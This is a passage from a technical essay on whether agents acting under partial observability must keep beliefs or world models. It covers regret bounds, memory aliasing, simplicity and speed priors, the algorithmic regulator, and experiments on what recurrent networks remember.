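Suppose average regret is 0.02 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25. Since $c(0.25) = 2/3$, the agent gets at most 6 percent of these bets wrong. Nayebi also requires that the event be likely in some confident bets and unlikely in others. If the event were nearly always likely, an agent could do well by betting on it every time without knowing anything about its history.

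Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this one assumes only good average performance and allows the agent to randomise. But it is still a theorem about behaviour, and it is not surprising that an agent that loses few bets makes few bad ones. Conclusions about memory require a further step.

### What it costs to merge two histories

If two histories, $h$ and $h'$, end with the same observation and leave the agent in the same memory state, the agent must bet on any test with the same probabilities after both. Suppose that a test's event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after $h$ and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after $h'$. If the agent bets for the event with probability $q$, it bets on the less likely outcome with probability $1-q$ after $h$ and $q$ after $h'$. These probabilities average one half for any $q$, so the agent's regret on this test, averaged over the two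 histories, is at least $c(\gamma)/2$.

Nayebi's memory theorem averages this loss over many pairs and tests. Draw a pair of histories and a test at random, and let $q_{\text{alias}}$ be the probability that the memory merges the pair and the test separates it with margin $\gamma$. Any policy that uses this memory has an average regret of at least

$$q_{\text{alias}}\,\frac{c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

With a margin of 0.25 and an aliasing mass of 0.1, the bound is $0.1 \times \tfrac13 = 0.033$. The factor of one third is the share of achievable success that an agent loses by merging the two histories. At exactly this margin, an agent that merges them wins 50 percent of its bets, while an agent that can tell them apart wins 75 percent. This loss occurs in a tenth of the cases.

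Conversely, an agent with average regret of 0.01 can have an aliasing mass of at most 0.03 at this margin. This limits how often the agent confuses histories that call for opposite confident bets, but the agent may merge other histories freely.

The same reasoning applies to a hidden condition that changes how the agent should interpret its evidence. If someone sometimes swapped left and right in the tiger agent's microphone for a whole day, the agent would have to remember which kind of day it was or lose bets on one kind. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to moods because they affect decisions across many tasks, but makes no claim about experience.

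The regret calculation applies to any choice between two plans, not only to prediction bets. If the plans have success probabilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, the regret is the probability of choosing the worse plan multiplied by $|u_1-u_2|/\max(u_1,u_2)$. An agent that merges histories therefore incurs regret in ordinary tasks too, whenever those histories require opposite choices. Without this generality, the conclusion could seem built into the tasks, since an agent that succeeds at prediction bets must be able to predict, and few agents earn their reward this way. But the smallest memory for a single policy keeps histories apart under the same condition, so the bets add something only because they cover more of what the agent might see.

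### From fair bets to probabilities

An agent can bet well by knowing which outcome is more likely, without knowing how likely it is. Nayebi proves this with a small example. A hidden variable takes the value 0 with probability $r$, which is more than one half, and the agent observes that value at every step from the next one onwards. Any event in the future observations has probability 0, $1-r$, $r$ or 1. The best bet is for the event if it includes an endless run of 0s and against it otherwise. This rule is the same for $r = 0.6$ as for $r = 0.9$, so the agent's bets don't determine $r$, even if they are all optimal.

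The corridor with the dial is a similar case within a single world. To bet on a door, the agent needs only the reported side, not the dial's reading, so two memory states are enough.

To bring out the probabilities, Nayebi changes the bets. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability $\lambda$. An agent that prefers the event to a 65 percent lottery but not to a 75 percent lottery has revealed roughly how likely it considers the event to be. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, let $\hat p$ be the fraction of them that the agent turns down in favour of the event. If its average regret on these choices is $\bar\delta_K$, then

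$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le 2\bar\delta_K + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

An optimal agent facing ten lotteries reveals its forecasts with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the agent's regret is 0.01, this bound rises to 0.15. Even with a very large number of lotteries, the bound falls back to 0.05 only if regret is at most 0.00125. The agent's choices depend on the history only through its memory, so its memory must distinguish forecasts this finely. Under further assumptions, the same choices also reveal the rule for updating the forecasts.

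In the corridor, ten lotteries at 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95 percent divide the dial settings into six bands. An optimal agent then needs 11 memory states, compared with two for fair bets and 98 for an information state. Each of the upper five bands takes two states, one for each reported side. The lowest band takes only one, because each door's probability there lies between 45 and 55 percent, so the best choices are the same whichever side was reported. The agent has to remember probabilities only precisely enough to choose correctly in these lotteries.

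Fair bets can sometimes replace lotteries if the environment itself is random enough. In the tiger problem, the best bet on the next report is "left" at every positive count. The probability that the next four reports will all be "left", however, is 0.444 at a count of 1 and 0.506 at a count of 2, so it is best to bet against this event at a count of 1 and for it at a count of 2. But an agent that merged the two counts would lose very little, because the wrong bet at a count of 2 still wins 49.4 percent of the time.

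Nayebi's memory can be any function of the history, even one the agent could not keep up to date. The need to update memory adds further demands. Suppose the tiger agent keeps listening and may have to bet on the next report at any time. It cannot merge counts of 1 and 3, because after two reports of "right" they become −1 and 1, and the optimal bets are then opposite. The same argument applies to every other pair of counts. An agent that always bets optimally must therefore keep the exact count, and so the exact posterior for the tiger, even though each bet depends only on which side has more reports.

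### What minimal agents have in common

Nayebi also asks when two agents must end up with the same memory. Each history determines the right answer to every test the agents might face, which is either for the event, against it, or too close to call. A memory is minimal if it merges all histories that have the same right answers. If two agents have minimal memories and almost no regret, and the tests are varied enough, their memory states correspond one to one.

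The two agents' memories correspond because the tests determine everything in them. An agent with low regret can't merge histories that the tests distinguish, and a minimal agent makes no other distinctions. If no test involves the lamps, neither memory records them. Two low-regret agents that are not minimal will still share the tested distinctions, but one might also remember the lamps and the other the order of the reports.

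The tests are varied enough only if, whenever two histories have different lists, some test has opposite confident answers for them. This condition is strict enough that, in the tiger problem, no bet on future reports meets it for counts of 0 and 2 at a margin of 0.25. At even odds, betting on "left" is as good as betting on "right", so an agent can treat having no evidence as evidence for the left and lose nothing on the next report.

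Nayebi relates this result to the idea that powerful AI systems converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The theorem supports a weaker form of that idea, in which agents converge on whatever their shared tasks test.

### Bets that bring the lamps back

Suppose that in the tiger problem with ten unrelated lamps, a curtain falls after many rounds of listening, so that the last observation is the same after every history. The agent then learns what it must bet on, which might be the next tiger report or how one of the lamps will read when the curtain rises.

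After many readings, an agent that remembers the lamps is nearly certain of their settings. Each reading is correct 15 times out of 16, so this agent wins about 94 percent of its lamp bets. An agent that remembers only the tiger reports wins half of them, a regret of 0.467 per lamp bet. If the eleven possible bets are equally likely, its average regret is at least 0.42, so no agent with low regret can ignore the lamps. If only one bet in a hundred is about a lamp, forgetting all ten lamps adds 0.0047 to the average regret, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 could have forgotten every lamp.

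Each family of tasks requires something different of the agent's memory at the moment it learns its task:

| Possible tasks | What the agent must know about the tiger | What it must know about the lamps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision at the usual payoffs | Whether either side leads by two or more | Nothing |
| One decision at varying payoffs | The posterior, as precisely as the payoffs require | Nothing |
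| Fair bets on the next report or a lamp reading | Which side leads | The likelier setting of each lamp |
| Lottery choices on the same events | The posterior, to the spacing of the lotteries | The posterior for each lamp, to the same spacing |

For the fair bets in the third row, the agent must remember eleven yes-or-no answers, which requires 2,048 memory states. This memory is large and mostly concerns lamps, but it contains no probabilities. The agent needs something close to the full belief only in the last row.

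The curtain also matters, because forgetting does serious harm to the agent's performance only when the agent cannot look again. Without the curtain, an agent with no memory of the lamps could predict that a lamp's next reading will match its current one and be right 88 percent of the time.

### Goals that refer to hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that cannot see the state and that randomise their actions. Such an agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities, provided its failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, the agent could choose at random for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.

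The proof doesn't involve beliefs about hidden states, although the result seems to imply that agents need them. Its goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. One such goal is to reach a certain state and take a certain action there $n$ times. An agent that moves at random will eventually do this without noticing. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two options, and after that, moving at random is optimal. The agent can ignore every observation, so it needs no posterior over the current state. It only has to know which option is more likely to come true.

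Cifuentes acknowledges that this result is strange. The theorem holds even in a world where every state looks the same, and it might fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. If the goals referred to observations rather than states, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know the transition probabilities. It is still an open problem which parts of a world an agent must know to achieve goals about observations.

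The sealed box behind the tiger's doors shows why it matters whether goals are about observations or the hidden state. No bet on future observations can force an agent to remember anything about the box, because the box's contents never affect what the agent sees. A goal about the contents could, but only someone with access to the hidden state could tell whether the agent had achieved it.

### How varied real tasks are

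Many agents have to remember information before they know what they will need it for. A household robot sees a room hours before someone asks it where the keys are, and a personal assistant hears about a trip weeks before it has to book it. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, notes that for robots, a state sufficient for ranking one policy's actions may not be enough for estimating forces or pursuing a different objective.

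Some designers of language-model agents have started to build such memories deliberately. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores several candidate conclusions about each attribute of its environment, with a probability for each, where earlier systems stored only one conclusion. On average it outperformed well-known alternatives on LoCoMo, which tests memory of long conversations, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. This is evidence that keeping degrees of uncertainty helps when questions come later. But the designers built in the probabilities, so the result does not show that varied tasks alone would lead an agent to keep them. The system also stores probabilities for each attribute separately, which is much less than a posterior over every possible state of the world.

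The main criticism is that no real agent is good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents succeed by knowing a few critical steps well, such as how to log in to a website or submit a form, and can be completely wrong about the rest. The paper proves that an imperfect agent of a certain kind cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level across goals of every length.

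That impossibility result is weaker than it sounds because it covers only deterministic agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, with no memory of what they have already done. Such an agent cannot follow an instruction to press one button and then another if the state looks the same both times. Richens and colleagues also assume competence only for goals up to a fixed length, and their proof uses only a small set of goals.

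The constructive result from Lu and colleagues is more useful. They test an agent on goals whose difficulty depends on a single transition, and show that good performance on these goals guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition. The guarantee covers only that transition, and it holds even if the agent fails everywhere else. For a transition probability of 0.5, goals of length 50 and a failure rate of 0.05, the error is at most 0.025, compared with 0.10 from the earlier bound. The result assumes a world with nothing hidden, but it is consistent with Nayebi's results, which show that an agent's competence in one area is little evidence of what it knows in another.

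Another objection, which Richens and colleagues recount, is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model. A robot that can go back and look for the keys does not have to remember where everything in the house was. This weakens the argument for keeping beliefs about things that stay put and are easy to check, but not about things the agent can observe only once, such as what someone said last week.

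Defenders can answer that rare questions add up. Suppose each task asks about one of a thousand lamps, chosen at random. An agent that remembers none of them wins half its bets, and an agent that remembers all of them wins 94 percent. But each lamp comes up only once in a thousand tasks, so remembering one more raises the average success rate by just 0.0004. An agent with room for a hundred lamps wins about 54 percent whichever hundred it remembers, so two such agents could do equally well on the same tasks while remembering entirely different lamps.

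## Whether a preference for simplicity selects the smaller statistic

One agent can be simpler than another because it carries fewer bits from one step to the next, runs a shorter program, or does less calculation at each step. Arguing that simplicity favours beliefs conflates these measures, which often rank the same agents differently. A preference for small memories favours the smaller statistic by definition. A preference for short programs can favour a Bayes filter over a small memory with complicated rules, but it gives little reason to run that filter over irrelevant parts of the state.

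### Three costs

An agent with $n$ memory states uses $\log_2 n$ bits of memory. Program length is the number of bits needed to write down the agent's rules for acting and updating its memory, including any tables and models they use. Computation is the number of operations the agent performs at each step.

Take a hypothetical POMDP with 100 hidden states, three actions and two observations, in which a good policy needs a controller with 1,000 memory states. Suppose that 500 bits are enough to describe the problem and another 500 to write a planning algorithm, and that a belief stores each of its 100 probabilities in 16 bits. Four agents could then perform equally well at very different costs:

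| Design | Carried between steps | Program length | Computation per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored transition table | 10 bits | About 21,500 bits | One lookup |
| Bayes filter, with planning at each step | 1,600 bits | About 1,000 bits | Up to 10,000 multiplications, then a search for the best action |
| Solve once and keep the resulting table | About 21,500 bits | About 1,000 bits | One lookup, after a long calculation at the start |
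| Solve again at every step | 10 bits | About 1,000 bits | The whole solution |

The agent in the last row remembers only the number of its current memory state. At each step it computes the entire controller from the model, looks up its action and next memory state, and discards everything else. This design is impractical, but its memory is as small as the first design's and its program is as short as the second's. It also never calculates the posterior given its own history. A preference for small memories and short programs would therefore favor it over the Bayes filter, so anyone who wants to derive beliefs from simplicity has to count computation as well.

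### A transition table against a Bayes filter

The figure of 21,500 bits comes from writing out the controller in full. With three actions and two observations, each memory state needs $\log_2 3$ bits to name its action and $\log_2 n$ bits to name the next state after each observation. The whole table takes

$$n\,(\log_2 3 + 2\log_2 n) \text{ bits.}$$

The table takes about 31 bits to describe for the five-state tiger controller and about 21,500 bits for a controller with 1,000 memory states, while memory grows only from 2.3 bits to 10. A better code would shorten the larger table somewhat, since the numbering of the states is arbitrary, but its length would still grow faster than $n$.

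The code for a Bayes filter is the same length for every problem. Only the model changes, and a small model can generate a large controller. If the tiger agent hears correctly 65 percent of the time instead of 85, the optimal controller grows from five states to eleven and its table from 31 bits to about 94, while the filter needs only a different number in its model.

A filter only produces a belief, however, and the agent also needs a rule that turns beliefs into actions. In the tiger problem this rule is a single threshold. In other problems the agent must either store the value vectors of many conditional plans, which makes the program long, or plan as it acts, which takes computation. If the filter, the model and the rule together take 1,000 bits, the table is shorter for controllers with up to 71 memory states, and the filter-based program is shorter for larger ones.

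A controller with a small memory doesn't have to be written as a table, though. The tiger controller counts the lead and opens a door when the lead reaches a limit. If the limit were 500 instead of two, the table would have 1,001 rows, but only one number would change in a program that counts. The comparison between 21,500 bits and a short filter therefore applies only to controllers without a pattern that a short program can express.

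### An upper bound on the length of an optimal policy

A short description of the environment always gives a short description of an optimal policy. Let $K(x)$ be the description length of $x$, the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a planning algorithm $S$ can find an optimal policy $\pi^*$ for an environment $E$ with known rewards, then

$$K(\pi^*) \le K(E) + K(S) + c.$$

The bound holds because a program can construct $E$, run $S$ on it and follow the resulting policy. The constant $c$ covers the few instructions that join these parts, and depends on the programming language. If the planner can only find a policy within some tolerance of the optimum, the bound applies to that policy. A controller with 1,000 memory states and no visible pattern can therefore have a short description if it is the solution to a problem that has a short description.

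The bound allows any planner, so it doesn't show whether the agent computes beliefs. One planner for the tiger problem could try every five-state controller, of which there are $3^5 \times 5^{10}$, or about 2.4 billion. It would solve ten linear equations for each controller, weight the answers by the starting probabilities, and keep the best controller overall. This program is short and finds the optimal policy without updating a probability. The bound also allows $S$ to run a Bayes filter and plan from its output at every step.

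It is also only an upper bound. The shortest program for the tiger policy may be the table, without the model that justifies it. Any other environment with the same solution also gives an upper bound. Removing the ten unrelated lamps leaves an environment with a shorter description, and specifying which of its eleven readings the agent should use takes only about 3.5 bits. The tightest bound of this kind usually comes from a model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect the solution.

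Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a planner that turns rewards into actions. They show that a preference for simplicity cannot recover both from the person's behaviour. A planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy is about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it changes the length very little, but attributes the opposite goals to the person. A policy that can be written as a filter plus a decision rule raises the same difficulty.

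### Environments with short models and long policies

Models are sometimes much easier to write down than the quantities an agent would need to act without them. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are zero. A circuit with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates can compute the rewards and transitions. No such circuit can compute the optimal values, because the agent can reach the reward only if the number of ones is even, and these circuits can't determine whether a long string has an even number of ones.

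But the agent doesn't need those values. It can flip the first two ones it finds, which is optimal whenever the reward can be reached and harmless otherwise. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs a general class of problems in which the model and the optimal policy are both simple and only the values are hard to compute. It also constructs problems with equally simple models whose optimal policies are NP-complete, by building a logic puzzle into the environment that the agent must solve to act well.

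Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) had already shown, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, that some compactly described decision problems have no optimal policy that can be written succinctly in any standard parametric form. The same is true even of policies that are only roughly good. By the upper bound, these policies still have short programs, namely "solve this model", but they have no short form that an agent could evaluate quickly.

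In such environments, a compressed agent benefits from containing a model and a search procedure. However, these results concern problems in which the agent sees the whole state. The model is a set of rules about how the world changes, so the results support the idea that short programs contain such rules, but not that agents track the probability of every hidden state.

### Simplicity priors and speed priors

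A simplicity prior gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. The program's memory use and running time don't affect its weight.

A prior of this kind therefore does little to penalise irrelevant beliefs. Suppose the tiger problem has a million independent, equally reliable lamps instead of ten. A program that tracks them needs one rule for updating a lamp and about 20 bits to encode their number. At eight bits per probability, its memory holds eight million bits about lamps. The prior still favours a program that doesn't track the lamps, because that program omits the rule, but the penalty for tracking a million lamps is not much larger than for ten.

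Other measures count time as well. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss two, the first of which comes from Levin (1984):

$$Kt = \min\,(\ell + \log_2 t), \qquad KT = \min\,(\ell + t),$$

where $t$ is the running time and the minimum is over programs that produce the object. Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) likewise gives less weight to programs that take longer to run.

$Kt$ adds only the logarithm of the running time, so it can rank agents very differently from $KT$, which adds the running time in full. If solving the POMDP with 1,000 memory states takes a billion operations, then over a run of 1,000 steps $Kt$ adds about 30 bits to the agent that solves the problem once and about 40 to the agent that solves it again at every step. Both totals remain far below that of the stored table. Under $KT$ both agents score at least a billion, and the table scores lower, at about 31,500 if each lookup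 takes ten operations. For the agent with a million lamps, $Kt$ adds up to 20 bits for the extra work, while $KT$ adds at least a million at every step.

Penalties on time therefore disfavour unused probabilities, though only weakly under $Kt$. We can't infer an agent's internal organisation from these penalties either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the planner that ignores rewards remains among the simplest explanations under both measures.

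All these measures depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could choose a language in which a single symbol stands for the preferred explanation. Changing the language changes every description length by at most a constant, which matters little for programs of a million bits. But the tiger controller is only 31 bits long, so the constant can determine which agent is shortest. The Bayes filter might be the shortest in a language with a built-in command for it, but would not be in a language designed for state machines.

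### The case for less than the posterior

If an agent keeps the full belief but its actions depend on only part of it, and it can update that part without the rest, then deleting the rest does not change how it acts. The new agent stores fewer bits and does less computation at each step. Its program is usually shorter too, because the deleted part had its own model and update rule. By this argument, all three measures of simplicity favor the smaller statistic over the full belief.

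Generic filtering code is short because one filter serves every problem, while each specialised memory needs its own design. This is a reason to prefer a filter to a long table, but it doesn't favour full beliefs, because the same filter also runs on the smaller model that leaves out the lamps.

A better objection is that it takes work to discover what is irrelevant. The lamps were labeled, but a camera image isn't already divided into useful and useless parts. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) uses a formal model in which every observation mixes something the agent controls with something that changes regardless of its actions, and the agent has to learn to extract the controllable part. Even then, the controllable part isn't always what matters for reward, as the example of the coin toss and the two buttons showed.

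Relevant information can also be hard to identify. Suppose 50 lamps light at random in each round, and the tiger is on the left exactly when an odd number of lamps in some fixed group are on. A set of lamps that leaves out any member of the group carries no information about the tiger. A learner who tested possible groups one at a time would have more than $10^{15}$ to try, and one who dropped every lamp that seemed uninformative by itself would drop the whole group. A complete model makes the task easier, but Dean and Givan's hardness result for describing the coarsest grouping shows that it can still be hard.

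But this extra work is part of the search for a policy, and a finished policy doesn't have to repeat it. A simplicity prior compares finished programs, regardless of how long they take to find. An agent with a full belief remembers every lamp, but it can use them to get the answer only if its model already contains the rule about the group. The extra memory does provide evidence from which the agent might learn the rule later, so the objection is strong while an agent is still learning and weak once it has finished.

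The remaining reply is that an agent can reuse a model across tasks. Suppose each task in some environment requires its own eleven-state controller, at 94 bits, while describing a task's payoffs takes 20 bits. If a model with a filter and a planner takes 1,000 bits, the model-based program is shorter in total once there are at least fourteen tasks. In a related result, *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization* (2022) uses a simple theorem to show that learning a model first can rule out more value functions than learning values directly from the same data. In the paper's experiments, learning a model helped in environments that have very many states but are built from separate parts, so that what an agent learns about one part carries over to new combinations.

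Reuse does favour models, but an agent with a reusable model doesn't have to track everything the model describes. If it learns its task before it observes its surroundings, it can use the model to work out what matters and remember only that. It needs wider beliefs only if it learns its task afterwards, as in Wentworth's theorem, and that need has little to do with program length.

### Compression and agent-like structure

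Some AI alignment researchers hope to prove that good performance under a size limit implies a particular internal structure. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes to run every policy in a wide class of environments, keep those that perform well, and discard those whose descriptions exceed some limit, which should remove lookup tables of whole histories. The hope is that the remaining policies have a world model (described as roughly like Bayesian inference), a planner, and a representation of values.

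The part about lookup tables is sound. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the minimum size of a lookup table for a given set of inputs and outputs. If $N$ inputs and their $N$ outputs are all different, the table takes at least $2N\log_2(2N)$ bits, so a program shorter than about 1,500 bits that answers 100 such inputs correctly can't be a lookup table. The post notes that a table may still be the shortest program when there are only a few inputs.

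But ruling out a table of histories still leaves many alternatives to beliefs. The tiger controller is also a table, with memory states as its rows, so 31 bits are enough for histories of any length. It fits within any reasonable size limit, performs optimally and contains neither a planner nor a rule for calculating probabilities.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives a similar example. If every environment is a maze without loops, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall always gets out. The post therefore requires a more diverse class of environments, though it says its proposal is not yet a conjecture because most of the terms lack definitions. The wall-follower would fail in a more diverse class, but the argument would also change, because the variety of tasks would then account for much of what the argument attributes to compression.

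A commenter on Wentworth's post raises a different difficulty. For any agent that builds a world model and then plans with it, the commenter describes an alternative agent that repeatedly samples possible world models and uses them to improve its current plan. This second agent should reach the same plan without ever storing a best model or a distribution over models, though it would generally need more computation. The commenter suggests trying to prove that the most computationally efficient agent must keep modelling and planning separate. A limit on program length alone wouldn't give such a proof, because the claim is about computation.

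### The Algorithmic Regulator

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses description length to make precise the idea that good regulators model their worlds. A world $W$ and a regulator $R$ are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a readout $x$, such as a record of errors. The regulator is good if the readout has a shorter description with the regulator on than with it off, and $\Delta$ is the difference in bits.

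Ruffini defines a model as shared information between the two programs:

$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R).$$

This is the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together. A simplicity prior over pairs of programs then gives

$$\Pr\big((W,R)\mid x\big) \le C\,2^{M(W:R)-\Delta}.$$

In the proof, the prior gives each pair $(W,R)$ that produces $x$ a posterior weight of about $2^{K(x)-K(W,R)}$. The world's description must be at least about as long as the unregulated readout's, since the world produces that readout by itself. Ruffini concludes that a large $\Delta$ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

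That conclusion is too strong. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so $M(W{:}R)$ is at most $K(R)$ plus a constant. The proof also produces a factor of $2^{-K(R)}$, which Ruffini drops to simplify the bound. With that factor restored, the gain from more shared information can at most offset the penalty for a longer regulator.

A regulator can achieve a large $\Delta$ while sharing little information with the machine it regulates. Suppose a machine prints an irregular stream of 1,000 bits, but prints zeros while a switch is held down. A regulator that just holds the switch makes $\Delta$ nearly 1,000 but shares only a few bits with the machine. If a second machine has no switch, a regulator can only cancel its stream bit by bit, so the regulator must contain the stream and shares about 1,000 bits with the machine. Each pair of machine and regulator takes about 1,000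 bits to describe, because the second regulator's copy of the stream adds almost nothing to a description that already includes the machine. The prior therefore gives the two pairs similar weight, and $\Delta$ is almost the same for both, even though they share very different amounts of information. Ruffini's more cautious statement, that pairs sharing more information get more weight when their separate lengths are fixed, does hold.

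For a compressed agent, the limit on $M(W{:}R)$ matters most. A regulator with a 31-bit program can share only about 31 bits of information with its world, however well it performs, so pressure towards short programs limits how much of a model of its world the agent can contain.

Shared information between programs is also very different from a belief. The journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), counts a thermostat that switches the heating on and off as carrying a very compressed model of the room. The tiger controller would count too, because its limit of two reflects the payoffs and the reliability of the reports, but neither device calculates a probability. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a general result by treating the model as an observer's interpretation of the agent, which also leaves open what the agent computes.

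### Which environments favour which side

The smaller statistic is better on all three measures when a few simple rules are enough for a single task, as in the tiger problem with ten unrelated lamps.

The posterior over the relevant part of the state has the advantage when pieces of evidence differ irregularly in strength. Suppose half of the tiger reports come with a buzzing sound and are right only 70 percent of the time. An ordinary report multiplies or divides the odds by 17/3, and a buzzing one by 7/3. Because 3, 7 and 17 are different primes, ordinary reports can never exactly cancel buzzing ones. The possible posteriors therefore lie arbitrarily close together, and for any two at which the agent should keep listening, some sequence of further reports moves one past the threshold for opening a door but not the other.

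Every optimal agent in this problem must keep the exact posterior for the tiger, and no finite controller is optimal. A table that rounded the posterior to 1,000 levels would take about 41,400 bits, because there are now four kinds of report. The filter needs only a few more bits, for the second reliability. An agent that can accept a small loss may do better still by running the filter and rounding its output, which keeps both the program and the memory small, but it still has no reason to remember the lamps.

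Simplicity favours the full belief only when one short rule describes the whole world, the relevant parts are hard to pick out, and memory and computation count for little. Suppose an agent needs an extra 200 bits of program to work out which lamps it can ignore, and each lamp it tracks takes eight bits of memory. If only program length counts, and the lamps all follow one short rule, tracking everything is simpler however many lamps there are. If a bit of memory counts as much as a bit of program, ignoring the irrelevant lamps is simpler once there are more than 25 of them.

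## What trained networks keep, and when it counts as a belief

Researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it stores, because they can't work this out by comparing the memory, program length and computation of possible agents. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps towards better performance, usually with no penalty for using memory, and nobody chooses what the network remembers.

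### Recurrent networks that learned values

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) ran an early direct test in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained recurrent networks to estimate $Q^*(h,a)$, the best return achievable after each history and action, without showing them hidden states or beliefs. They used the true model to compute the beliefs separately. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the network's memory vector $m$ and the belief $b$, the number of bits of information either one provides about the other.

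The estimate comes from a second neural network $f$, which learns to give high scores to true pairs of memory and belief and low scores to shuffled pairs. For any such $f$,

$$I(m;b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[f(m,b)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(m,b)}\big],$$

so training $f$ to maximise the right-hand side gives a lower bound on the information.

The experiment compared five recurrent cells: the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the minimal gated unit, and two bistable cells designed to hold information for a long time. Each network had two layers with 32 units, and the results are averages over four training runs.

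In one task, the T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where a treasure (reward 4) lies either up or down. Only the agent's first observation shows which. A corridor of length 50 gives 102 combinations of position and treasure side before the maze ends. Nothing in this version is random, so the agent's belief is always certain. An optimal agent visits all 102 states equally often, so its memory can carry at most $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits at this length, and about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 at length 100. In both mazes, no network with less than about 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

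Five bits is far more than the policy needs, because an agent that can see when it is at the junction has to remember only one bit, the side of the treasure. But these networks were learning values. With a discount factor of 0.98, the best achievable return rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction, so a network must track how far the agent has walked to get every value right. It must also remember the side to value the two turns correctly later. Any updatable memory that determines the optimal values therefore has to distinguish all 102 states. The full belief is the smallest statistic that does so in this maze, so finding it in these networks is not evidence that networks tend to learn full beliefs when something smaller would be enough.

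The other task was Mountain Hike, in which an agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. Across all cells and stages of training, return rose with information about the belief:

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
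| T-Maze, length 50, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because return and information both increase during training and would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The comparison between cells is more informative. In the mazes, the LSTM struggled to reach a high return and also carried less information about the belief.

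### Forgetting what does not matter

Lambrechts and colleagues then added state variables that had no effect on the original task. Each drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. Like the lamps behind the tiger's doors, these variables are predictable from their past, so a full belief has to include them.

During training, the networks gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the GRU networks had reached the optimal policy in the T-Maze. This is the best experimental evidence that learning from reward favours keeping the relevant part of the belief rather than all of it.

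The networks did not forget the irrelevant variables completely. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the GRU still carried more information about them than about the relevant variables, because four drifting numbers contain much more information. One of the bistable cells was an exception to the trend. Its information about irrelevant variables did not fall in the T-Maze even when there was only one, and with four it learned neither the relevant belief nor a good policy. The estimates are lower bounds, so some of the information that seems forgotten may have remained but become harder for the second network to extract.

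In a further test with the GRU, the information about the belief also rose during training when the agent's actions were partly or entirely random instead of chosen by its own policy, though it was lower with more randomness. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to exploration during training and to Q-values generally needing a richer statistic than an optimal policy does.

### Three training signals compared

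To test how the training signal affects learning, Ni and colleagues trained agents with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and changed only one part of the training objective. One agent learned its representation from values alone. Another also predicted its own next representation, as the definition of an information state requires, and a third predicted the next observation instead.

On simulated robots whose full state was visible, agents that predicted their next representation learned much faster than agents that learned from values alone, except on the most complex robot. Ni and colleagues then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation as distractors. As the number of distractors grew, the agent that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than the one that predicted its own representation, as the theory would suggest. But the agent that learned from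 values alone did worst, although its objective did not require it to predict the distractors.

These distractors were fresh noise at every step, so they test whether an agent can ignore part of its input, but not whether it can forget something persistent, such as a lamp setting. Ni and colleagues also didn't measure what the agents remembered about the distractors, only the reward they earned.

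The order changed in 20 small grid worlds without distractors, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and earns a reward only on completing the task. Predicting observations worked best, predicting the next representation came second, and predicting values alone came last.

Since a constant memory satisfies P2, a network can also improve its self-prediction by keeping less, and training can remove information the agent needs. When Ni and colleagues let training adjust both the prediction and its target, 50-dimensional representations collapsed to far fewer dimensions, and returns fell. Holding the target fixed during each update largely prevented this in the robot tasks.

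### Agents that must work out their task

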